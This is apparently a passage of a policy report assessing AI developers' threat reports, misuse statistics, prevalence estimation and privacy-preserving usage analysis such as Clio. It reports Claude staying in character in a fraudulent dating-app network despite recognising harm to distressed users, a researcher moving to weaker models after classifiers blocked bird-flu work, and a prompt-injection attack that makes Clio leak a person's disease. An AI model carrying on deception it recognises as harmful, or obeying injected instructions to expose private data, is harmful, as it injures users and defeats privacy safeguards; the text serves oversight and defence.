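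An influence operation can be dangerous even if it reaches very few people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the Breakout Scale for missing operations that work through personal relationships, and one of Anthropic's own cases supports the criticism. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, and they compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included arrest histories. Anthropic put the operation in Category 2 of the scale. That may be correct, but such a conversation or profile could lead to someone in Iran being imprisoned even if no post ever spread. For such operations, a developer should also report how many people the operators contacted or profiled.

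### A Russian espionage group

GTG-20006 spied on governments, armed forces and drone manufacturers, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic reports that one operator speaks Russian and that the group's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the US and British governments say are part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. This means that Anthropic's evidence doesn't contradict the earlier reporting, but not how much it adds. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July. That supports Anthropic's account of the intrusions more than its account of who was using Claude.

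Anthropic says the group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Much of the work ran automatically, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The most important gain was speed, because the group could quickly replace its software once defenders learned to recognise it.

That is a serious finding, but it is hard to tell how much of it concerns Claude, because Anthropic names Claude for some tasks and writes only "AI" for many others. Anthropic does not say which Claude model the group used or give figures for how fast the group worked before. It says it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, so a before-and-after comparison of even one task would have been valuable. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now outpace defenders, but qualifies this with "at least in theory".

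Anthropic is more specific about the thefts. It found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. The group stole mail records from at least eight organisations. From a North African government authority, it stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. These figures are not equivalent and can't be added together, because an organisation on a target list has suffered much less than one whose mail was stolen.

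The eventual harm depends on what the spies did with the material, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also does not say how it found the group, how long the group had been using Claude, or whether it warned each victim. It may have withheld some of this deliberately, because an intelligence service would want to know how it was detected. But readers need the dates to judge the safeguards, since six months of undetected use would reflect worse on them than a ban in the first week.

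### A network of dating apps

GTG-15001 is closer to ordinary fraud. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles shown to users were AI personas. Users in the United States paid to keep talking to them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio hired people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls.

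Anthropic says much less about who ran the studio than about how it worked. It publishes app names and web domains but no company name, and it gives little of its evidence that the studio was in China. Other companies can still act on the domains and app names, but a court would need more evidence.

The model's contribution is unusually clear. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or at most about 94 per person on average. Writing that many would have taken roughly 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours every day. This estimate is rough, and a human team might have achieved the same income with fewer messages, but it gives a better idea of the uplift than the word "scale". Anthropic also specifies what other companies' models did, including editing profile pictures and suggesting replies for the hired workers.

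Anthropic could see more in this case than a developer could in the invented fraud on the building firm, where the fraudster sent the emails himself. Claude talked to the dating apps' users directly, so the deception passed through Anthropic's systems. As people give models more of the work, developers will have better evidence about attacks and will find it harder to say that the harm happened elsewhere.

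Anthropic reports that Claude stayed in character in nearly all the sampled conversations. In a few, Claude's reasoning showed that it had recognised the harm, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but it carried on. Anthropic explains that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and that no single conversation revealed the business behind it. This admission is useful because it suggests that filters that examine one conversation at a time will miss this kind of fraud.

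The extent of the harm the network did is largely unknown. Anthropic does not report the network's revenue, its number of paying users or when it started. The 25,000 people were exposed to the deception, but some may have paid nothing, while others may have lost a great deal of money or trusted a persona for months. Apple, Google or a payment company might be able to find out. Anthropic sent details to Apple, Google and other AI developers, but does not mention notifying the users.

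### What the form is good for, and where it misleads

Threat reports give defenders leads. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI thanks Anthropic for publishing a case that OpenAI could link to an actor it had disrupted the year before. Neither company could have seen from its own logs that the same people had used both models. The reports also include indicators of compromise, which security teams can check against their own records.

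Reports of misuse give policymakers examples that are more concrete than a test score. The consultant in Mali built a national surveillance system with one Claude subscription, and the part that writes dossiers on phone numbers no longer requires a warrant. This case can lead a legislator to ask specific questions that would not come up from a programming benchmark, such as whether developers should verify the identity of customers who do security work.

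Readers can also use a misuse case to check what a developer has written elsewhere. In its February risk report, Anthropic disclosed that Sonnet 4 had lighter protections than Opus 4.6. In May it discovered that a researcher had spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help. If that is right, the stronger safeguards worked as intended, and the lighter protection of older models was tolerable in this instance. But the case also confirms that people fall back on older models, so developers need to keep checking what those models can do.

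The main weakness of these case reports is that the companies choose the cases. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Its September report has nine influence operations, six cases on conventional weapons, five on biology and one on fraud. These numbers don't show how often people use Claude for each purpose. To learn what is typical, readers need counts across many accounts, such as those in the study of 832 banned accounts discussed in the next section.

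Readers should be equally careful with the trends Anthropic draws from its cases. One of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and the evidence includes a single French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 of 42 targets. This shows that one person with AI can do a lot of damage, but Anthropic chose the cases for their novelty, so readers can't tell from them how many such people there are or whether most of them fail. Developers can also write only about misuse they have detected, so the most skilful users may be missing altogether.

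A model's absence from selected cases is weak evidence that nobody misused it. Anthropic reports that none of its cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation. Stronger safeguards may well be part of the reason, but Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview only in April, months into the period.

Distillation raises a further problem, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping it. The company accuses seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of covertly copying Claude's abilities, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July. Anthropic can reasonably argue that this is a safety issue, because a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. It also found that some of the developers had passed their own customers' private data to Claude.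 But the company would have a business reason to object even if the copies were safe. Distillation belongs in a separate report, or at least a separate count, so that 151 million exchanges with a competitor do not make fraud or surveillance look small.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have such interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) exposed accounts, probably from China, that were trying to influence American arguments about AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes an edited image of a data centre that one of these accounts posted. The operation may be entirely real, but OpenAI benefits if readers associate opposition to data centres with China. Google sells threat intelligence and offers readers of its tracker a product demonstration. These interests are a reason to look for outside confirmation, which is often hard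 to get, as a later section explains.

### What every case account should contain

The headings of OpenAI's August case are a good start. If every report used the same, fuller set of fields, readers could compare cases from different developers and notice what is missing.

| Field | What the developer should publish |
|---|---|
| Selection | Why it chose this case, and roughly how many similar ones it found |
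| Lead | Whether the first sign came from a filter, an employee, another company, a victim or the press |
| Dates | The first known misuse, the detection, the ban and any later return |
| Actor | Who it thinks was responsible, how confident it is, and what kind of evidence it has |
| Access | Which model the actor used, through which product or reseller, and with which safeguards |
| Model's contribution | What the model did, separately from the work of people and of other companies' models |
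| Safeguards | In general terms, what they stopped and what they missed |
| Uplift | An estimate with its baseline, or a statement that the developer has none |
| Harm | Separate figures for targets, successful attacks and losses, with the source of each |
| Response | Which accounts it closed, and whether it told victims, authorities and other companies |

Some of the harm figures that developers publish come from the offenders themselves. In February, OpenAI described a romance scam whose operators may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. It warned that these numbers came mainly from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and that it could not verify them. Criminals and propagandists who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate, so developers should not present their figures as if they were as reliable as a bank's record of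 losses.

Even a rough count is useful in the selection field. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Readers who know this are less likely to assume that every scientist using Claude in those countries is working on a weapon.

Developers won't be able to fill in every field. They should mark each gap "unknown" or "withheld", so that readers can tell whether a company never learned how much money the victims lost or knows the amount and has decided not to publish it.

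## Which statistics on misuse would be informative?

Companies choose which cases appear in their threat reports, so only statistics can show how common misuse is. But the statistics developers publish are mostly counts of what they caught. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), for example, states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Misuse may have increased that much, but the rise could also reflect growth in Claude's users, better detection of violations, or a few resellers opening new accounts as fast as Anthropic closed the old ones.

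### What developers count now

Anthropic has published ban totals for every half-year since the second half of 2024, starting with *Platform Security* (2025). The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
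| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled in 2026. Either Anthropic banned more people wrongly or it became more lenient on appeal. Fewer than 4% of the banned accounts appealed that half-year, so the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned may be a small share of the wrongful ones.

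Anthropic does not break down its ban totals by reason. The August edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentions only bans for violating the usage policy. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) adds violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. A banned account may therefore belong to someone who was writing ransomware or who logged in from a country where Claude is not allowed. The wider wording came before the jump to 11.4 million, so it does not explain the jump.

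The number of banned accounts also does not show how many people were banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that a single reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Readers cannot turn the number of bans into a rate either, because Anthropic does not publish its number of users. It says only that its monthly users in the European Union are well below 45 million, the threshold for the strictest rules.

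Anthropic and OpenAI also publish how many reports of child sexual abuse they send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 and OpenAI sent 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The companies differ in size and in what users can upload, so the gap is weak evidence of which service offenders prefer. OpenAI also explains that several reports may concern the same user or image.

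Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) puts OpenAI's reports at 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 a year later, a 79-fold rise. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled over about the same period, so reports per user rose about twentyfold. The per-user rate is a much better measure than the raw count, but it still depends on how many ways users have to submit abusive material, and OpenAI attributed part of the rise to new features that let people upload images. Anthropic's figures are hard to compare across years because it has changed both its detection method and its unit. In early 2025 it only compared uploads with known images, and counted 613 pieces of content. It has since added classifiers that recognise new images, and in 2026 it counted reports.

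EU law requires online services to publish statistics on content moderation, which is how they enforce their rules on what users post or do. These could in principle supply the missing statistics on AI misuse, but the reporting template was designed for services where users publish content to each other. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its Claude.ai service and notes that the template does not always suit it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* discloses that the company records warnings to users in the category for suspension of service, so someone who reads only the spreadsheet could mistake a warning for a ban. In its report for 2024, under a heading about accuracy and possible error rates, OpenAI reported a 42% improvement on an internal test but no error rate.

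Neither company regularly publishes an estimate of prevalence, the share of all use that is misuse, whether or not anyone detected it.

### From flagged conversations to prevalence

Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations in a month and 1,000 of them are serious misuse. The prevalence is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The developer's classifier catches 90% of the misuse (its sensitivity). It leaves 99.9% of the harmless conversations unflagged (its specificity) and wrongly flags the other 0.1%.

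| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,999 | 100,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

The classifier is right 99.9% of the time, but only about one in 112 flagged conversations is misuse. If the developer announced that it had blocked more than 100,000 dangerous requests, it would exaggerate the problem a hundredfold.

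A developer that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. The flagged share has two parts: the misuse that the classifier catches (sensitivity × prevalence) and the harmless conversations that it flags by mistake ((1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)). Solving for prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged share is 0.00100899. The numerator is 0.00100899 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.00000899, and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.899. Dividing them gives a share of 0.00001, which corresponds to the correct count of 1,000 conversations.

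The correction works here only because the specificity in the example is known exactly. If the developer believed it was 99.91% instead of 99.9%, the same flags would give 0.00010899 / 0.8991, or about 0.000121, and the estimate would rise from 1,000 conversations to about 12,100. With an assumed specificity of 99.89%, the estimate would be negative.

To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, the developer would have to run the classifier on about 380,000 conversations known to be harmless, and the twelvefold problem would remain. Reducing the error to the size of the prevalence would take about 38 million such conversations. For rare misuse, the share of conversations that a classifier flags is therefore nearly useless as a measure of prevalence, even after correction.

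Mistakes about sensitivity distort the estimate less. If the classifier caught only 45% of misuse and the developer thought it caught 90%, the estimate would be half the true figure. But sensitivity is harder to measure, because the developer can test the classifier only on misuse that somebody has already recognised. It can have employees imitate attackers and count how many of their attempts the classifier catches, though real attackers may be more inventive. It can also compare its detections with reports from outside. If other companies report 20 abusive accounts and the developer had already caught only five of them, the classifier's sensitivity is probably well below 90%.

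Sensitivity also affects trends. If a developer raises its classifier's sensitivity from 45% to 90%, the number of cases it catches will rise from 450 to 900, even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

### Random audits

Human reviewers can correct much of the classifier's error by checking a random sample of the conversations it flagged. In a sample of 1,000 from the example, reviewers would find about nine real cases, which is statistically consistent with about 400 to 1,700 real cases among all the flagged conversations. Checking 10,000 would narrow the range to about 700 to 1,100. The reviewers have to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming just 1% of the harmless conversations in the sample of 1,000 would add about ten false cases to the nine real ones.

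A developer cannot find the misuse its classifier missed by checking flagged conversations, so it has to examine a random sample of all conversations. This works well for common kinds of misuse. If 0.2% of conversations were petty fraud, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 cases, and the developer could report a prevalence between about 0.12% and 0.31%.

When misuse is rare, a sample will often contain no cases. Misuse may still be occurring, but the result limits how common it is likely to be. If the prevalence is p, the probability of finding no cases in n randomly chosen conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after finding no cases in n conversations, one can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

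A developer that reads 10,000 conversations and finds no serious misuse can therefore say that the prevalence is probably below 0.03%. In 100 million conversations, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 30,000 cases, thirty times the real number in the example. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the developer would have to read 300,000 conversations and find no serious misuse.

The developer can reduce the work by sampling unevenly. Conversations that the classifier scored as slightly suspicious but did not flag are more likely to contain missed misuse, so the developer can read more of those and give each a smaller weight in the estimate. It can also have a model do the first reading, but it would then need to correct for that model's error rates in the same way. Either way, most of the sampled conversations belong to innocent people, and the next section describes methods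 of grouping and summarising conversations that expose less of their content.

Even a perfect audit would reveal little about the rarest kinds of misuse. If one person in the world is using a model to plan a biological attack, a random sample will almost certainly miss them, and a prevalence of one in a billion would sound comforting despite the danger. For such rare misuse, testing how sensitive detection is would be more useful than estimating prevalence.

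### What social media companies have learned

Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the measure as the share of all content views on Facebook or Instagram that were of content breaking Meta's rules. Reviewers label a sample of views. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them. It publishes a 95% range, or only an upper limit when violations are too rare for a good estimate.

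Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a prevalence of 0.07–0.08% for nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%. These ranges show both the direction of change and the uncertainty in the estimates, which ban totals do not.

YouTube publishes a similar figure, the "violative view rate". Google's *Transparency Report* defines it as the estimated proportion of views that go to videos that break the site's rules, excluding spam. Readers cannot use these figures to rank YouTube against Meta, because YouTube combines most violations in one rate while Meta publishes a separate rate for each category. The NZ Herald reported that YouTube declined to disclose the total number of views when it introduced the measure. Readers need that total as well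 as the rate, because a small percentage of a huge number of views still means that many people saw something harmful.

Counts of removals can change very differently from prevalence, so they can mislead when published alone. Meta (2026) reports that it took action against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a rise of almost 60%. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users who were fake went from about 4% to about 5%.

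The choice of denominator can also make the same mistakes look small or large. In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) noted that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. In its later report, Meta put its enforcement precision on Facebook at around 91%, which means about 9% of enforcement actions were wrong. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of all content and the second is a share of enforcement actions. Someone whose post Meta has removed needs the second figure to judge how likely the removal was to be a mistake.

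Prevalence figures can also mislead, because they can rise when a company changes its rules or the way its reviewers label samples. Instagram's figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta says that it only "appeared to increase", because better training had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Google's log of changes, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, records that stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025. If the companies had not disclosed these reasons, a reader would have concluded that the sites had become worse, when the companies had become stricter or more careful.

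A shared template does not remove these problems. The European Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* that people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms against 630 million individual decisions that the platforms had filed in a public database. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some had given conflicting information in the two places. YouTube also reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, so any per-user rate based on that figure would be far too low.

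Meta's method would need changes before an AI developer could use it. Meta assumes that harm is proportional to views, but usually only one person sees a conversation with a model, and the harm depends on what that person does next. Meta also excludes private messages, which are more like conversations with a model than public posts are. Prevalence measured by message could rise sharply because of a single customer, such as the dating-app studio in Anthropic's September threat report, so a developer should publish prevalence by account as well as by conversation.

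### A year of banned hackers

The most detailed misuse statistics that any AI developer has published come from a study of hacking. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for violating its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had detected the accounts. The researchers chose these from all the accounts banned for such activity because there was enough detail to work out which techniques each person had used.

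For each account, the researchers summarised the activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, from scouting a target to damaging it. The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. As Guru and colleagues explain, it is the sum of three parts:

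- threat, up to 35 points, for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection
- vulnerability, up to 35 points, for how far the model could help with the requested harm and how risky the product was through which the person used it
- impact, up to 30 points, for actual or potential consequences

Security specialists often multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the whole risk zero. The researchers added them together instead because they wanted an account to stand out even when one part was missing, for example when someone had built working malware but no victim was known. The score therefore measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can have a fairly high score even if its user hasn't harmed anyone.

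Most people in the sample used Claude for preparation. Two-thirds (560) had it help write malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading to other computers in a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users still employed about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

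The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase".

That remark deserves more weight than the study gives it. Suppose a third of attackers were at medium risk or higher throughout. If Anthropic became about two and a half times better at catching them, and no better at catching the rest, their share of the banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% even though the mix of attackers had not changed. Such an improvement seems quite possible in a year when the company was investing heavily in its safeguards. The selection could have a similar effect if investigators began to write fuller summaries of serious cases.

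The score could also rise without any change in what attackers want. Its second part depends on what the model can do and is highest for programming tools that can act on their own. As Claude became more capable and more people used such tools, the same person with the same plan could have received a higher score. The higher score would reflect a real increase in danger caused by the model.

Guru and colleagues do have evidence that the activities themselves changed. Between the two halves of the year, looking for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits their interpretation, since phishing usually happens before a break-in and looking for accounts happens after it. But better detection of late-stage attacks would produce the same pattern.

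The study is good evidence about what people have used Claude for. It shows that some fairly unskilled people ask for help with the late stages of an attack, and it can help defenders decide what to look for. It cannot show how many hackers use Claude, what share of users they are, or whether either number is growing, although its first key finding is that the number of such attackers is growing. Anthropic banned more than two million accounts in 2025 but does not say how many were involved in hacking.

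The next edition will be even harder to compare with this one because Anthropic has used the results to update its classifiers for the highest-risk users. Anthropic could keep the editions comparable by running the old classifiers alongside the new ones, and by having the same reviewers score a random sample of accounts from both years without knowing which year each came from.

### Figures worth publishing

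Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has listed usage information that developers might share. The list, in Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, includes model inputs and outputs, usage by country, sector and purpose, total chat time, and the applications that other companies build on a model. Pratt and Tanjaya separately recommend disclosing safety incidents, violations of the terms of use, and the developer's response to them. They found little evidence that companies running closed models shared usage information, though Anthropic was an early exception. They also found little evidence that organisations published summaries of their monitoring results.

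Data on usage by purpose would be especially useful for interpreting misuse statistics. Ten thousand flagged requests about malware are more likely to be legitimate if ten million security professionals use the model than if hardly any do. But the list covers usage in general, so a developer could follow it closely without publishing enough for anyone to estimate how much misuse its safeguards miss.

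The following figures would fill that gap. A developer should publish them separately for each main category of misuse, such as fraud, hacking and biological weapons, because a combined total would mainly reflect the most common and least harmful kind.

| Figure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total use | Conversations and active accounts in the period, for each product |
| Coverage | Share of that use which the developer can examine at all, leaving out, for example, customers with zero data retention |
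| Prevalence | Estimated share of conversations, and of accounts, that involve misuse, from a random sample, with the sample size and a 95% range or upper limit |
| Sensitivity | Share of known misuse that the safeguards caught, and where the known cases came from |
| Precision | Share of flagged conversations, and of bans, that reviewers confirmed in a random check |
| Enforcement | Accounts banned, by reason, with an estimate of how many people or groups were behind them |
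| Delay | Median time from an account's first known misuse to its ban |
| Changes | Any new policy, classifier or labelling rule, with the old and new figures for one overlapping period |

Some of these statistics could help attackers. A fraudster who learned that a developer catches only 30% of fraud on a particular product could choose to use that product. A developer could instead publish a broad range for sensitivity and give the exact figure to a regulator. Publishing the other rows carries much less risk, and developers probably already have most of the data for total use, enforcement and delay.

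### The penalty for looking harder

A company that searches carefully will find more misuse than one that doesn't, and a newspaper comparing the two may call the careful one more dangerous. Pratt and Tanjaya list fear of legal or market scrutiny among the reasons companies share so little. This concern is reasonable, and ban counts offer no good way to address it.

Audited prevalence partly avoids penalizing developers that search harder, because a small sample leaves a high upper limit. Suppose one developer examines 300,000 random conversations and finds three cases of serious misuse, while a competitor examines 1,000 and finds none. The first can say with 95% confidence that its prevalence is below about 0.0026%. The second, by the rule of three, can say only that its prevalence is below about 0.3%, which is more than a hundred times higher. If both publish their sample sizes and upper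 limits, the first developer's result will look better even though it found more cases.

A company that improves its methods can protect itself in a similar way by applying the old and new methods to the same month and publishing both results. Readers can then see how much of an increase comes from the improvement. Meta and Google explained such changes in words, but publishing both figures would have been better.

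This doesn't help against a competitor that publishes nothing, which is a good reason to ask all large developers for the same figures. It also doesn't help against a competitor that defines misuse narrowly, or whose reviewers decide every doubtful case in the user's favor. To reveal such differences, an outside body could send each developer the same few hundred invented conversations, have the developer's reviewers label them, and publish how many each company counted as misuse.

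## How can usage be studied without reading people's conversations?

A developer can estimate how common a kind of misuse is, such as requests for fraudulent emails, by auditing a random sample of conversations without knowing whose they are. Several developers have therefore built systems in which a model processes the conversations and human analysts see only totals and descriptions of groups. The next section covers the separate task of reviewing a named user's conversations.

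### How Clio works

The best-documented system is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a sample of conversations into a map of what people use Claude for:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
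2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the answers whose numbers are close.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
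6. Clio arranges the groups from broad categories to narrow ones and shows them to analysts.

Clio might summarise the request from the fraudster who targeted the building firm as "write payment emails in the style of a company executive", leaving out the firm's name and the £80,000. If only he and a few others made such requests, Clio would discard the group. If thousands did, an analyst would see the group's title and size, and could check how often Claude had refused.

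Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that price, a developer could process the 300,000 conversations in the previous section's example for about $150, but would still have to correct for the model's mistakes.

The researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones. The test also covered only topics, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing this accuracy for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

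"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" reports a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, which scored how much private information survived each stage of Clio's processing. The test found none in the final output. This is good evidence that Clio rarely leaks private information by accident, but nobody in the test was trying to make it leak.

### Finding coordinated abuse

Grouping conversations can expose abuse that no single conversation reveals. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, but Anthropic investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also led Anthropic to accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to others that resold access to Claude (Tamkin et al.). Because Clio compares meanings,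 it found some accounts that a search for identical text would have missed. The same approach might help against frauds like the network of dating apps.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. A model gave each conversation a "concern score" from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they differed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Finding common errors this way takes little effort, but the researchers treated the model's score as the truth, so they could not detect misuse that both the model and the classifiers missed.

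Clio has much weaker privacy protections when Anthropic uses it for safety. For this work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The reassuring test on 5,000 conversations is therefore weak evidence that Clio protects privacy in safety work. A developer that credits a "privacy-preserving" tool with catching abusers should state which protections were on at the time.

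### Fixed labels in the ChatGPT study

In a 2025 study, OpenAI and outside economists analysed about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to a summary from Harvard. Software removed personal details, models labelled the messages, and no one on the research team saw what users had written.

The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* explains that the researchers worked in a "data clean room", a secure environment that ran only queries approved in advance and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) adds that OpenAI used five classifiers, each with a fixed set of labels, up to 333 in one case.

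Fixed labels make it easier to compare one month with the next, but they are poor at revealing anything new. If no label describes a novel kind of scam, the classifier will put it under another label, perhaps "writing". Clio can find a category nobody expected, but two runs on the same data will produce different groups. In an appendix, Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and Clio's open-ended groups for understanding what each category contains.

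OpenAI now regularly publishes usage data under the name Signals. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and leaves out accounts that organisations manage. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, observes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's public data concentrate on work and the economy. The companies could use the same methods to publish regular figures on misuse.

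### An attack on Clio

Annamalai and colleagues showed how an attacker could make a system like Clio reveal a particular person's secret. In their scenario, the attacker knows a user's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the user has discussed with Claude. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that mention the same age, gender and symptom. These conversations also contain hidden instructions for Clio's models to include the disease in the summary, a technique called prompt injection.

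If the target's conversation joins the planted ones, the group reaches the minimum size of 50 and Clio keeps it. Otherwise Clio discards the group. The minimum size is meant to protect the target, but the attacker can use it to learn when the attack has worked.

The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio by adding 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, to 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. When the copy ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess. A more cautious version answered only when it found a matching summary, which happened in 17% of cases, and it was right every time. It still extracted 2% of the diseases when the dataset had 100,000 conversations and the attacker knew five symptoms.

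The cautious attack extracted the disease from 163 summaries across four families of models, and Clio's privacy check flagged none of those summaries. The checking model gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It discloses the sampling period only after a study ends, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. Random sampling is an even greater obstacle. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the study, and the target's conversation would still have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being included.

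Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's privacy then depends on how hard it is to plant many conversations, and that malicious actors reportedly already run automated accounts on that scale. They also point out that outside researchers, or their acquaintances, might know a study's design in advance.

Anthropic's reply is fairly convincing for small random samples, but users would lose that protection if a developer analysed all its traffic. The results are also a good reason not to rely on a model to check for leaks. Kairouz, however, works at Google and helped develop Urania, a rival system that resisted the attack better.

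### What differential privacy guarantees

Urania relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what a study publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised calculation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results:

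Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one conversation can make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. So someone who sees the result learns very little about whether that conversation was in the data, however much else they know.

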